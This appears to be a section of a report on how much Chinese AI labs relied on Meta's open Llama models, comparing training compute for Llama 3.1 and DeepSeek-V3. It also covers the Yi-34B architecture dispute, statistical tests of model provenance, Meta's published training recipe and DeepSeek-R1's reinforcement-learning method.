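### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 on the same cluster

DeepSeek and Meta released their models five months apart and trained them on about the same amount of text, so the two make a good comparison. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares their chip use to argue that better algorithms can keep improving models even when the supply of compute stops growing. Meta puts the training of its model at 30.84 million GPU-hours, and its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports using up to 16,000 chips.

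| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2024 | December 2024 |
| Chips | Up to 16,000 H100s | 2,048 H800s |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.788 million |
| Training text (tokens) | Over 15 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Weights used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Days on 2,048 chips | 627 | 57 |
| MMLU (general academic questions) | 87.3% | 88.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 50.7% | 59.1% |

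DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would have needed about 627 days, or more than 20 months, to repeat Meta's run (the GPU-hours divided by 2,048 and then by 24). Meta's 16,000 chips could have done it in about 80 days if all of them had worked throughout. Each developer ran its own tests, so the small gap on MMLU means little, but V3 was clearly not the weaker model.

The 627-day figure is based on an H800 doing as much work per hour as an H100. The two have the same peak speed, as Denain and Wu note, but the H800's slower links can leave chips idle while they wait for each other's results. DeepSeek's engineers trained V3 without tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic inside each layer across several chips and needs a fast link between them. They also gave each eight-chip server eight fast network connections to other servers. A lab that trained Meta's model on H800s without similar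 changes might have needed more than 627 days.

A rough check suggests that DeepSeek overcame the handicap. Training takes about six operations per weight used per token, so V3's pretraining took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3×10²⁴ operations. Dividing that by the total chip time in seconds gives about 3.4×10¹⁴ operations per chip per second. The same calculation for Llama, with its published 3.8×10²⁵ operations, gives the same figure. To reach that speed, DeepSeek stored many of its numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which raises the H800's peak speed by about half.

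V3 therefore took fewer GPU-hours to train mostly because it did less arithmetic. As a mixture-of-experts model, it used 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, while Llama 3.1 405B used all 405 billion. Llama used 11 times as many weights per token and took 11 times as many GPU-hours.

### What a release actually saves

The 627 days look like a measure of what Meta gave away, but they measure what Meta spent. A Chinese lab saves only what it would otherwise have spent itself:

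saving = chip time for the lab's cheapest way to an equally good model, including the experiments behind it − chip time spent adapting the release

In late 2024, DeepSeek could train a comparable model with the least computing by using its own design. The final run took 57 days on 2,048 chips, while training Llama 3.1 405B on the same cluster would have taken 627. Llama's release would therefore have saved the cluster more than 20 months if the saving is measured by Llama's training time, but less than two months, before counting experiments, if it is measured by DeepSeek's.

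Adapting the release could use up even that saving. Chinese is not among the eight languages Meta lists as supported by Llama 3.1. A lab that wanted a strong Chinese model would probably have continued pretraining on Chinese text, which would take about 2 million GPU-hours per trillion tokens at the rate of Meta's original run. On 2,048 chips, one trillion tokens would take about 42 days, while DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 54 days. Beyond about 1.3 trillion extra tokens, training V3 from scratch would therefore have taken less compute. Fine-tuning on much less text would have taken far less compute, but it would also have improved the model's Chinese less.

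The release was more useful to labs without DeepSeek's methods. Meta's mid-sized model, Llama 3.1 70B, took 7 million GPU-hours to train, or 142 days on 2,048 chips. A lab that knew only how to train conventional models could have saved most of that by downloading it. A small company with 200 chips would have needed about 580 days even for a run as efficient as V3's, so in practice it wouldn't have trained such a model. NTIA described this kind of case when it wrote that open models could help countries build what they "may not have been able to build otherwise". But even with the release, a company with 200 chips would not have reached the frontier.

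Counting experiments could raise the saving considerably. Before a final run, developers try out designs at small scale, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and for 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's over later periods. If the share for V3 was similar to those at Z.ai and MiniMax, developing it took between 12 and 23 million GPU-hours, enough to keep 2,048 chips busy for about 250 to 460 days.

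Those figures are only a rough guide. Denain and Wu measured shares of spending across everything each company was working on, and some experiments behind one model also help with the next. MiniMax also makes video models, and excluding those lowers its share to about 12%.

Still, the experiments are the best reason to think that the saving was large. A lab that downloads a finished model doesn't have to test which settings would have ruined it. Denain and Wu looked for this saving by checking whether followers spend a larger share of their compute on final runs than a company at the frontier. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide. Their test also can't separate the effect of open releases from that of rumours, published papers and the outputs of closed models,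 all of which can spare a follower some experiments.

### What weights cannot replace

A lab that downloads the best free model still needs chips for three kinds of work, and it needs a great many of them to reach the frontier.

A lab that has open weights still needs chips for research. The weights come from a successful run and reveal little about the alternatives that failed or how the training data was assembled. To improve on the model, a lab has to test ideas, often at a scale large enough to show whether they will work in a full run. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even though both can learn from the companies ahead of them. By late 2024 progress also depended more on reinforcement learning, which requires a lab to have its own software and practice tasks. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 5–20% of their peak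 speed in such training, against 15–35% in pretraining, so each useful operation would take more chip time.

A lab that wants a model much larger than the openly released ones generally has to pretrain it itself. Epoch AI adds that even a lab that could copy a rival's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to run the training, during which the rival would keep advancing. A lab that only adapts other companies' releases is limited to the best published model plus whatever its own further training adds, and Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed the frontier by a fairly steady margin.

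Labs also need chips to serve users, and a freely released model can require more computation for this than one built in-house. Generating a token takes arithmetic roughly in proportion to the number of weights in use, so Llama 3.1 405B needs about 11 times as much as V3. For a company with few chips and many customers, that extra computation could soon outweigh the 57 days it saved on training. DeepSeek's efficient designs were valuable partly because they reduced the computation needed to serve users, which no Llama weights could have done for the company.

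Epoch AI judges overall that labs with a tenth of their rivals' compute probably can't make up the difference by copying methods and learning from stronger models. It reasons that a method available to everyone benefits labs with more and less compute alike, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Published weights are a partial exception, because a company like OpenAI has better models of its own and gains little from downloading Llama. But they help a Chinese lab only until it catches up with the published model.

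### Uses that need only a good model

Much of the alarm about Llama in China concerns uses that don't require a frontier model. A company that wants a customer-service assistant or a document search tool can fine-tune a free model cheaply. This may be the largest benefit of open releases to the Chinese economy, and NTIA's point about moving money from training to products applies here. But this benefit doesn't show whether Chinese labs could build models as good as OpenAI's.

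In November 2024 Reuters reported that six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT from an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. The report caused a strong reaction in Washington. According to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that a bill allowing controls on open models was necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands".

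CBS News reported that Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone called the alleged role of a "single and outdated version" of an American model irrelevant given China's own investment. Meta had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Foundation for American Innovation, which wanted Meta to stop publishing its strongest models, made much the same assessment. The researchers had described ChatBIT in a June 2024 paper, and by the time of the Reuters report DeepSeek-V2.5 rivalled Llama 3 70B on most tests. Chinese developers could therefore make a much stronger model than the one in ChatBIT without Meta's weights. A military adaptation can be dangerous even if it is far from the frontier, which is a reason to worry about open weights, but a separate issue from whether Chinese labs needed them to reach the frontier.

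Using an open model to generate training data is more relevant to the dispute. Meta's terms for Llama 3.1 allow developers to train other models on its outputs, so a Chinese lab could have used the 405-billion-parameter version to write millions of example answers for a model of its own. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 into another model takes about 4 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions that pretraining requires. It thinks distillation may reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability severalfold, though it calls the evidence patchy.

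The best figures come from the small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. On AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. Of the models trained on its answers, the Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. None of those that Epoch AI lists equalled R1. A lab that learned from Llama could therefore expect to get most of the way to Llama's level and to need its own chips and research to go further.

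## What Chinese models inherited from Llama

Free weights save a lab chip time only if the lab uses them. The argument about scarce chips therefore depends partly on whether the leading Chinese models of 2023 and 2024 started from Meta's weights or only shared Llama's design. The best-known dispute over this concerned Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion weights from 01.AI, a Beijing start-up that the AI researcher and investor Kai-Fu Lee founded in June 2023.

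### The dispute over Yi-34B

01.AI published Yi-34B's weights in early November 2023 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Within days, the user ehartford wrote there that Yi had exactly Llama's architecture, except that two of its tensors (blocks of weights) had different names. He asked 01.AI to adopt Llama's names, because much existing software for Llama models found each tensor by its name. Another user compared the two models' code and saw no other change to the architecture, though Yi had a new token vocabulary, twice the size of Llama's.

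Richard Lin, who ran 01.AI's open-source work, apologised in the thread. He wrote that engineers had renamed parts of the code during training experiments and forgotten to change them back. The company denied that it meant to hide where the design came from, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*. It also said the design was based on the proven structure of GPT, OpenAI's series of models (TechNode, 2023). Outsiders can't check whether the renaming was an accident. Hartford saw nothing improper in the borrowing itself and told the Post that models may share an architecture and still be trained on completely different data.

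Some users suspected a legal motive. Meta's Llama 2 licence forbade using its materials to improve other language models, and one user argued that Yi would fall under that licence if it ran on Llama's code. A developer of Hugging Face's software answered that the licence did not cover the Hugging Face version of the code. 01.AI switched to Llama's format. When JosephusCheung asked in *Ownership of Yi model derivatives* whether Yi was now a derivative of Llama, the company replied that the label in its files referred only to the architecture.

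The matter reached a much larger audience on 21 February 2024, when the New York Times published *China's Rush to Dominate A.I. Comes With a Twist*, which used Yi as its example. The newspaper reported that some of Yi's technology came from Llama and that Lee's company, 01.AI, then built on it, "training its system with new data to make it more powerful". Most readers would conclude that 01.AI had taken Meta's finished model and trained it further.

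01.AI published its technical report, *Yi* (2024), two weeks later. The company said it had pretrained the models from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and it attributed the models' quality mainly to careful filtering of that text. Lee also said the company had followed standard industry practice.

EleutherAI, a research group that trains and publishes open models, sided with Lee. It argued that the Times had misread the Hugging Face thread, which was a compatibility request like those EleutherAI had often received about its own models. EleutherAI wrote that all large language models use nearly the same building blocks, and that Meta had invented none of the ones Yi shared with Llama 2. It said models differ mainly in their training data, and that Meta had not given useful details of its own data or released the software it used to train Llama from scratch.

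The Times was right that some of the technology came from Llama. The *Yi* report states that Yi's code "is based on LLaMA's implementation". EleutherAI therefore went too far when it wrote that Yi was no more "built on" Llama 2 than on Google's PaLM. Google never released PaLM, so 01.AI could not have copied its code. EleutherAI also had some interest in presenting such borrowing as normal, since it gives its own models away. But the question that matters for chips is whether 01.AI trained its own weights, and the Times article wrongly suggested that it had not.

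01.AI could afford to train Yi from scratch instead of using Meta's weights. Pretraining takes about six operations per weight per token, so Yi's 34 billion weights and 3.1 trillion training tokens required about 6.3×10²³ operations. At the speed DeepSeek later got from its H800s, that would take about 500,000 GPU-hours, or $1 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. Slower chips would have needed more hours, and the experiments beforehand cost extra, but investors had just valued 01.AI at $1 billion.

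01.AI also made choices that it couldn't have taken from Meta. It gave its model 34 billion weights so that a compressed version would fit on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. To make up for the smaller size, it trained the model on about three times the amount of text that would have used its chips most efficiently.

### The features they shared

EleutherAI lists four changes that separate Llama 2 from Google's original Transformer. Yi has all of them, and Google or Chinese researchers helped invent each one.

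The first is the SwiGLU activation function. Every Transformer layer contains a small network that processes each token separately. In the original design this network multiplies its input by one matrix of weights, applies a simple function that sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. With SwiGLU the network computes two versions of the input and uses one to control how much of the other gets through:

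output = D × (σ(Gx) · Ux)

Here x is the input, G, U and D are weight matrices, σ is a smooth function called Swish, and the dot denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Noam Shazeer of Google Brain introduced SwiGLU in 2020, and it slightly improves quality. The third matrix would add weights, so 01.AI made the matrices narrower. The older network has two matrices of 4h × h weights, where h is the width of the model, and Yi has three of 8h/3 × h, so both have 8h² weights in total.

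Chinese labs copied rotary position embeddings from Llama, but the method was invented in China. Researchers at Zhuiyi Technology published it in 2021, and EleutherAI helped to make it popular in the West. The method tells the model the order of the words. Attention, the step in which each token draws information from others, compares tokens by multiplying lists of numbers, which on its own takes no account of their positions. The rotary method rotates each token's list by an angle proportional to its position. For example, it rotates the lists for tokens at positions 5 and 8 by 5θ and 8θ, so their positions affect the comparison only through the difference, 3θ, which is the same for any two tokens three places apart.

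The pre-norm arrangement makes training more reliable. Each part of a layer adds its result to a running total carried through the network. The numbers can drift out of a useful range, so the network rescales them. The original Transformer paper described rescaling the total after every addition. A pre-norm model instead rescales only the copy that enters each part, leaving the total unchanged. Several groups proposed this change, including Chinese academics working with Microsoft Research Asia. The two tensors that 01.AI renamed belong to these rescaling steps.

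Grouped-query attention reduces the memory a model needs to run. In the original design, each attention head keeps its own set of entries in the key-value cache. In 2019 Shazeer proposed that all heads share one set, and in 2023 Google researchers proposed grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares a set. Yi-34B has 56 heads and 8 shared sets, so its cache is one-seventh the size it would be without sharing.

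Meta used grouped-query attention only in the largest Llama 2 model, while 01.AI also used it in its 6-billion-weight model and found no loss of quality. 01.AI also changed a setting in the rotary method so that a model trained on passages of 4,000 tokens could handle 200,000 after some extra training. These changes are real but small. The company's list of differences from Llama also includes SwiGLU, which Llama 2 already had.

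### Three relationships to Llama

Chinese models of 2023 and 2024 fall into three groups according to what they took from Meta:

| Relationship to Llama | Examples | Pretraining the lab did itself |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's weights, trained further | Chinese-llama-2-7b, ChatBIT | None, or some extra text |
| Llama-like design, own weights | Yi, Baichuan 2, Qwen 1.5, the first DeepSeek LLM | All of it |
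| New design, own weights | DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek-V3 | All of it |

Models that started from Meta's weights inherited the most from Llama. Nobody has a good count of them, but there were clearly many, and Meinhardt and colleagues write that many labs started this way. In March 2024, researchers from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had built Wu Dao, warned Premier Li Qiang of "a serious lack of self-sufficiency". Mendoza (2024) reported for Semafor that they thought Chinese firms relied too much on Llama. The article is a poor guide to how firms relied on it, because it doesn't separate those that used the weights from those that used the design, and it wrongly describes Llama as a system that developers used to train ChatGPT.

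Yi is one of the models that have a Llama-like design but their own weights. The *Yi* report puts Baichuan, from the start-up of the same name, and Alibaba's Qwen in the same tradition, which it traces from Google's Transformer through GPT-3 to LLaMA. DeepSeek's first language model also belongs in this group, since the company described its design as a common open-source one.

DeepSeek left this group when it released V2, which compresses the attention cache. However, EleutherAI notes that most new models use SwiGLU and rotary embeddings, and a lab that invents a better attention method usually keeps the other standard parts.

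### Testing where a model came from

A model's weights are much better evidence of which group it belongs in than its tensor names. Weights begin as random numbers, and training never quite erases that starting point. Names aren't conclusive, because a developer can change them all in minutes, and two models can have identical names and architectures without sharing any weights.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether one model descends from another. The units inside each layer have no natural order, since a developer could shuffle them and get a model that behaves identically. Unit 12 of one model should therefore resemble unit 12 of another if one descends from the other, but not if the two had separate random starts. The test pairs each unit in the first model with the most similar unit in the second and checks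 whether the pairs line up in order. It gives a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good between models that began separately.

The Stanford team tried this on 21 models with the architecture of the 7-billion-weight Llama. The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including one in which a model had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after starting from Llama 2. Meta's first LLaMA and Llama 2 share a design but tested as unrelated, with a p-value of 0.60. Yi and Llama 2 would also test as unrelated if 01.AI's account is true. Comparing Llama 2 70B with Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, gave a p-value too small for the computer to represent, so Miqu almost certainly descends from Llama 2 70B.

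A different test works even when the two models have different sizes or vocabularies. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the models' embeddings, the tables that give each token its own row of numbers. They take the tokens that both vocabularies contain and calculate the rotation that best turns one table into the other. For a descendant, the rotation leaves every column almost where it was, or merely reorders the columns. For unrelated models, it is random. They score the agreement with a number t, which can be at most n, the number of columns, and the chance of reaching t by accident is at most roughly

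n! × e^(−t²/2).

The factor n! allows for every possible reordering of the columns. With 896 columns, the score t is meaningful only above about 102. To test the method, Zhang and Goldstein discarded the embeddings of a small Qwen model, gave it a different vocabulary and trained it on 12 billion tokens. The score reached 326, which has a probability of about 1 in 10²⁰⁸⁰⁶ of occurring by chance. The inherited layers had pushed the new embeddings back into the old arrangement. The method failed early in that training, when the new embeddings were still crude. Adding random noise to disguise a copy ruined the model long before the test stopped detecting it.

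Zhang and Goldstein also applied the method to 25 well-known models. It found every relationship they already knew about, and they report none between Llama and DeepSeek-V3.1 or Moonshot's Kimi K2. Some Chinese labs did reuse weights, but from their own models. Alibaba, for example, made two mixture-of-experts models by enlarging smaller Qwen models. Because models can be enlarged, the fact that Yi-34B differs in size from every Llama 2 model makes copying less likely but doesn't rule it out.

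For Baichuan and Qwen, the most direct evidence comes from activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a text. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) fed the same 200 questions and answers to Llama 2 7B and other models, then measured how similar the other models' activations were to Llama's on a scale from 0 to 1. In the layer used for most of the tests, Llama's descendants averaged 0.997, while Baichuan 2, Qwen 1.5 and other models with no known link to Llama averaged 0.22.

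That result is less secure than the gap suggests. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method on seven other model families. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.72, and all of them scored above 0.5, the level below which Zhang and colleagues regard models as unrelated. The high scores are partly a statistical effect, since even random numbers can score 0.98 with only 200 samples. But unrelated pairs still averaged 0.65 after a correction, probably because models that learn from similar text represent it in similar ways. One small Qwen model scored closer to a separate Qwen model than to its own fine-tuned version.

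This flaw makes unrelated models look related, so it can't explain why Baichuan 2 and Qwen 1.5 scored low. Qwen2.5-7B, a later Alibaba model, also looks independent of Llama. *AttnDiff* (2026) changed single words so that a text contradicted itself, then recorded how the models' attention shifted. The shifts were similar among descendants of Llama 2 7B but different in Qwen2.5-7B.

In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues list 01.AI among developers who claimed to have trained a model but had adapted someone else's. They cite a source for this but don't measure it. The evidence that Yi is independent is mostly 01.AI's own account, plus the doubled vocabulary and, in the smaller model, attention weights shaped differently from Llama's. Yi's and Llama's weights are both public, so anyone who doubts the company can run the tests.

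### What the tests miss

All of these methods test for inherited weights, but a lab can benefit from another lab's model without inheriting any. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count two models as independent if their random starts were separate, even if one learned from the other's answers. Zhang and Goldstein do the same for models trained on identical data. These methods would therefore classify a Chinese model that learned from Llama's answers as unrelated to Llama.

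Tests based on a model's answers can detect some of this inheritance. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that compares the next words two models predict for random prompts and checks whether they match more often than those of unrelated control models. It doesn't need the weights, so it also works on closed models. But Zhang and Goldstein point out that models with different origins often give nearly identical answers, so unusual questions are more revealing. In one reported case, people compared two models' answers about the inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones.

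Someone can also disguise a model's origin by shuffling its units after fine-tuning, which makes the exact version of the Stanford test fail. The team built a second version that withstands shuffling, but its p-values have no mathematical guarantee.

Weight tests also have trouble detecting any kinship looser than a shared starting model. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models and found that earlier weight tests reliably recognise a shared starting model, but can hardly tell models of different sizes in one developer's series from unrelated models. The paper separated these two groups by comparing how the overall size of the weights changes from layer to layer. This suggests that a developer's training methods leave their own pattern in the weights, which could one day help show whether one company had followed another's recipe. However,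 the results concern models from a single developer, and a lab that borrows a rival's methods may not leave so clear a pattern.

### What a copied design still saves

A lab that copies a design and trains its own weights still has to do all the pretraining, but it avoids some experiments. Llama 2 gave 01.AI no secret inventions, as EleutherAI correctly says, but Meta chose the four proposals it adopted from a published literature with far more, most of which never became standard. Meta showed that this combination trained reliably at up to 70 billion weights, which separate papers could not have shown.

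A lab deciding for itself whether to adopt each of the four features would have 16 combinations to test. Testing each with 1% of the compute for a run of Yi's size would take about 80,000 GPU-hours, or 16% of the final run. The lab could reduce that by dropping bad options early, but some faults appear only at full size, and one failed full run would use more compute than all the small tests together.

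The *Yi* report mentions extensive preliminary experiments on architecture, after which 01.AI concluded that Llama's design needed few changes. The company's timetable suggests that having a ready-made design still helped. It released a competitive model about five months after its founding, and in that time it also had to assemble a team, filter trillions of tokens and complete the training. 01.AI has publicly thanked the Llama community for reducing the work of building from scratch. For a start-up, the weeks saved probably mattered more than the computing power saved.

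Using Llama's architecture also spared developers work by making their models compatible with existing tools. This made the models easier to adopt, but no more capable. By late 2023 programmers had written many free tools to run, compress and fine-tune Llama models. One user in the Yi thread got Yi working in such a tool by changing little more than names. A developer with an unfamiliar design has to write this software itself or persuade others to, while its customers wait. EleutherAI thought Llama had become so standard that departing from its architecture and names was a disadvantage.

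Compatibility with Llama also ties a lab to Llama's design. Liang gave that up when he chose a new structure for DeepSeek's V2. A lab that kept strictly to Llama's format to use Llama's tools couldn't have compressed its attention cache as DeepSeek did.

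## What published papers, recipes and code supplied

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek wrote that its engineers had built its training software, HAI-LLM, "from the ground up". A few months later, the company thanked the open-source community, "without which our progress toward AGI would not be possible", and named two American tools it relied on. The statements don't conflict, because HAI-LLM runs on top of PyTorch, but they allow both sides of the debate over whether Chinese labs managed by themselves to quote DeepSeek in support.

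The strongest Chinese labs trained their own weights, so most of what they took from the West was knowledge and software. Whether this means they relied on open releases depends partly on what counts as a release.

### Two readings of the same facts

A few days after DeepSeek released R1, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that the company "has profited from open research and open source", giving PyTorch and Llama as examples (post reproduced in Kellogg, 2025). The anonymous Chinese engineer who rebutted Amodei also pointed to open papers and shared code, but to argue that DeepSeek hadn't needed OpenAI's secrets.

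LeCun's PyTorch example is stronger than his Llama example. DeepSeek confirms that it trains with PyTorch, but nobody has found Llama weights in its large models, and Meta's weights went only into some of the small models trained on R1's outputs. LeCun also had an interest in the argument, because his post claimed that open models were overtaking closed ones, and Meta had bet on open models.

Some people accused DeepSeek of free riding on Meta and Alibaba. The Linux Foundation's *DeepSeek Proves It* responds that open-source developers expect others to build on their work. That is a fair reply to the accusation, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek could have managed without Meta's and Alibaba's work.

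Testimony from inside Chinese companies has the same ambiguity. In *China closing the AI gap with the rest of the world*, Tobin and Metz reported for the New York Times in July 2024 that a dozen technologists and researchers at Chinese companies had called open-source technologies a key reason for China's rapid progress. These people were in a position to know, but the article doesn't separate weights from code, or Western releases from Chinese ones. In its examples, 01.AI built on Meta's technology, while a Stanford team's model, Llama 3-V, turned out to be based on a Chinese system. The article also calls Baidu one of the few Chinese companies building AI "entirely from scratch". If that means training one's own weights, Alibaba, Baichuan and DeepSeek did so too.

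### Where to draw the line

Some of the published research and code that Chinese labs used would almost certainly exist even if Meta had kept Llama private. Google published the Transformer as research in 2017, most of the ideas that Yi shares with Llama came out as separate papers, and Wu Dao's developers were already using PyTorch in 2021. Meta's long report on Llama 3 is different because it describes how the company trained those particular models, and a company selling access to them would have had little reason to publish it. Ball wrote in January 2025 that American frontier labs had largely stopped publishing such detailed accounts, with Meta the notable exception.

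The test is hard to apply in some cases. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private but described the model in enough detail for the PanGu-α team to copy its filtering method. DeepSeek's V3 uses multi-token prediction, which Meta researchers proposed in a 2024 paper. The method trains a model to predict several tokens ahead instead of only the next one, so it learns more from each passage. DeepSeek changed the design so that each extra prediction builds on the one before. If Meta had become secretive about Llama, it might also have stopped its researchers from publishing this method.

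The answer to the report's question changes with the line. The effects in this table are rough judgements:

| What disappears | Example | Effect on Chinese labs | Effect on American labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Llama 3.1 405B | Small for labs that pretrained their own models, large for those that fine-tuned Meta's | Much the same, with start-ups losing most |
| Also the recipes and code published with the weights | Meta's Llama 3 report | More experiments and more failed runs | Much the same for start-ups, little for OpenAI |
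| Also separate papers and general software | The Transformer, PyTorch | Years of delay | Years of delay |

Losing the Transformer and PyTorch, which are in the bottom row, would have slowed American labs as well as Chinese ones. People who say that Chinese labs could never have reached the frontier without the West usually have that row in mind, and they are right about it. The view that the releases didn't matter is usually based on the top row. If Meta stopped publishing, the loss would mostly be in the top two rows. The value of the middle row depends on how much a recipe adds to the papers that would exist anyway.

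### What a recipe adds to a paper

A research paper usually reports one idea, often tested on small models, while a recipe describes which ideas worked together in a full-sized model. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, released in July 2024, was the most complete recipe a leading American company had published by then.

Meta gives its final mix of training text as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. It reports that Markdown, a simple formatting notation, made the model worse when most of the training text came from the web, so its engineers stripped it out. They also deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. When they read the deleted lines, they found good text among the menus and cookie warnings, but the rule produced much better models, so they kept it. A lab that judged the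 rule only by reading the deleted text might have dropped it.

Meta also used Llama 2 to choose the training text for its next model. Engineers had Llama 2 label sample documents by whether they met a written standard of quality, then trained a small, fast classifier to reproduce those labels. Anyone with Llama 2's weights could have done the same. A Chinese lab that did so would have benefited from Llama even if its own model used none of those weights. There is no evidence on whether any lab did.

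The recipe also covers how to size a model. Meta's researchers trained many small models, none with more than 10²² operations, about 1/3,800 of the final run. They found that the best number of training tokens, N, rises with the compute budget, C, roughly as

N = 0.29 × C^0.53.

Under the formula in Meta's Llama 3 paper, ten times the compute needs about 3.4 times as much text. For its budget of 3.8×10²⁵ operations, Meta extrapolated to 402 billion weights and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what it then used. But the printed formula gives only about 10.5 trillion tokens for that budget, and rounding can't explain the whole difference. A lab that copied the formula would have prepared over a third less text than it needed. It would have done better to copy the method and run its own small models, which take very little compute.

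Some training settings change with model size, so a paper about small models can mislead a lab training a large one. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Meta's peak rate was 3×10⁻⁴ for its 8-billion-weight model and 8×10⁻⁵ for its 405-billion-weight one, so a lab that used the smaller model's rate for the larger one would have taken steps nearly four times as large as Meta's. Meta also tried ending pretraining with extra mathematics problems, which raised the smaller model's score on a school mathematics test by 24% but barely improved the largest model's.

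Finally, Meta reported 466 interruptions over 54 days of training, more than eight a day, and traced about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled almost all the interruptions, and people had to intervene significantly only three times. A team planning its first very large run would learn from this that it needs automatic recovery before it starts.

These details would have saved a start-up with a conventional design a good deal of trial and error. They were worth less to DeepSeek, partly because the two choices that made it famous went against the main advice in Meta's recipe, the best American one of 2024. Meta decided against a mixture-of-experts design to keep training stable. DeepSeek used one and reported that it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Meta also avoided complex reinforcement learning after pretraining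 because it found such methods less stable and harder to scale, but R1 owes its reasoning to that kind of training.

By then, knowledge was also moving from Chinese labs to Western ones. Meta credits DeepSeek for an approach it followed in building its system for extracting code and mathematics from web pages.

### Software

In training, PyTorch runs the arithmetic on the chips and calculates how each weight should change after a mistake. Software a level above it splits a model too big for one chip across many. Nvidia's Megatron-LM does this, and Wu Dao's developers could combine it with their own software. DeepSeek is a poor example of dependence on Megatron-LM because it wrote its own replacement, HAI-LLM. Even so, HAI-LLM combines several published techniques for dividing up the work with one of DeepSeek's own, DualPipe.

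The second tool DeepSeek named, vLLM, generates text from a finished model and handles many requests at once without wasting memory. Digital Watch's *AI firm DeepSeek opens up on model deployment tech* traces it to the University of California, Berkeley. DeepSeek modified vLLM to run its own models. Meta used the same memory technique while post-training Llama 3 and reports that it more than doubled the speed of generating candidate answers. Losing vLLM would therefore have slowed both Meta and DeepSeek.

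Labs that use free software also inherit its flaws. When DeepSeek's engineers trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, they found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of accuracy when it adds up the results of 8-bit multiplications, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. A few existing 8-bit training programs, including Nvidia's, used this low precision by default. DeepSeek fixed the problem by moving the running totals to a more precise part of the chip every 128 numbers. Engineers who couldn't modify the software would have been stuck with the errors.

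### DeepSeek-R1, which had no recipe to follow

R1 is the hardest case for people who think Chinese labs needed open releases, because the model it had to match, OpenAI's o1, was closed. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, without releasing weights or a recipe. It disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason through a chain of thought, a written series of steps before the answer, and that results kept improving with more of this training and more time to think. It showed a few sample chains of thought but hid the raw ones from users, citing competitive advantage among its reasons.

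Four months later Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published a full account of how they had reached similar results. They began with R1-Zero, training it from V3's pretrained weights without any worked examples of reasoning. The training repeated one cycle:

1. Give the model a question with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem or a programming task.
2. Have it write 16 separate attempts, each with its reasoning followed by an answer.
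3. Check the answers by rule: compare a number with the known solution, or run the code against test cases. Add a small check that the attempt is in the right format.
4. Adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The last step uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which scores each attempt against the others in its group:

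advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts at a question are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so training needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time. The team repeated this for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million attempts.

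R1-Zero's score on AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without having been shown how. Its answers also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. For the released version, R1, the team added several thousand cleaned-up reasoning examples, more reinforcement learning and ordinary assistant training.

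| Test | o1-preview | o1 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.6% | 74.4% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3% | 77.3% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1,258 | 1,673 | 1,444 | 2,029 |

DeepSeek and OpenAI ran separate tests, but R1-Zero was clearly in the same class as o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek reached that level without seeing OpenAI's method.

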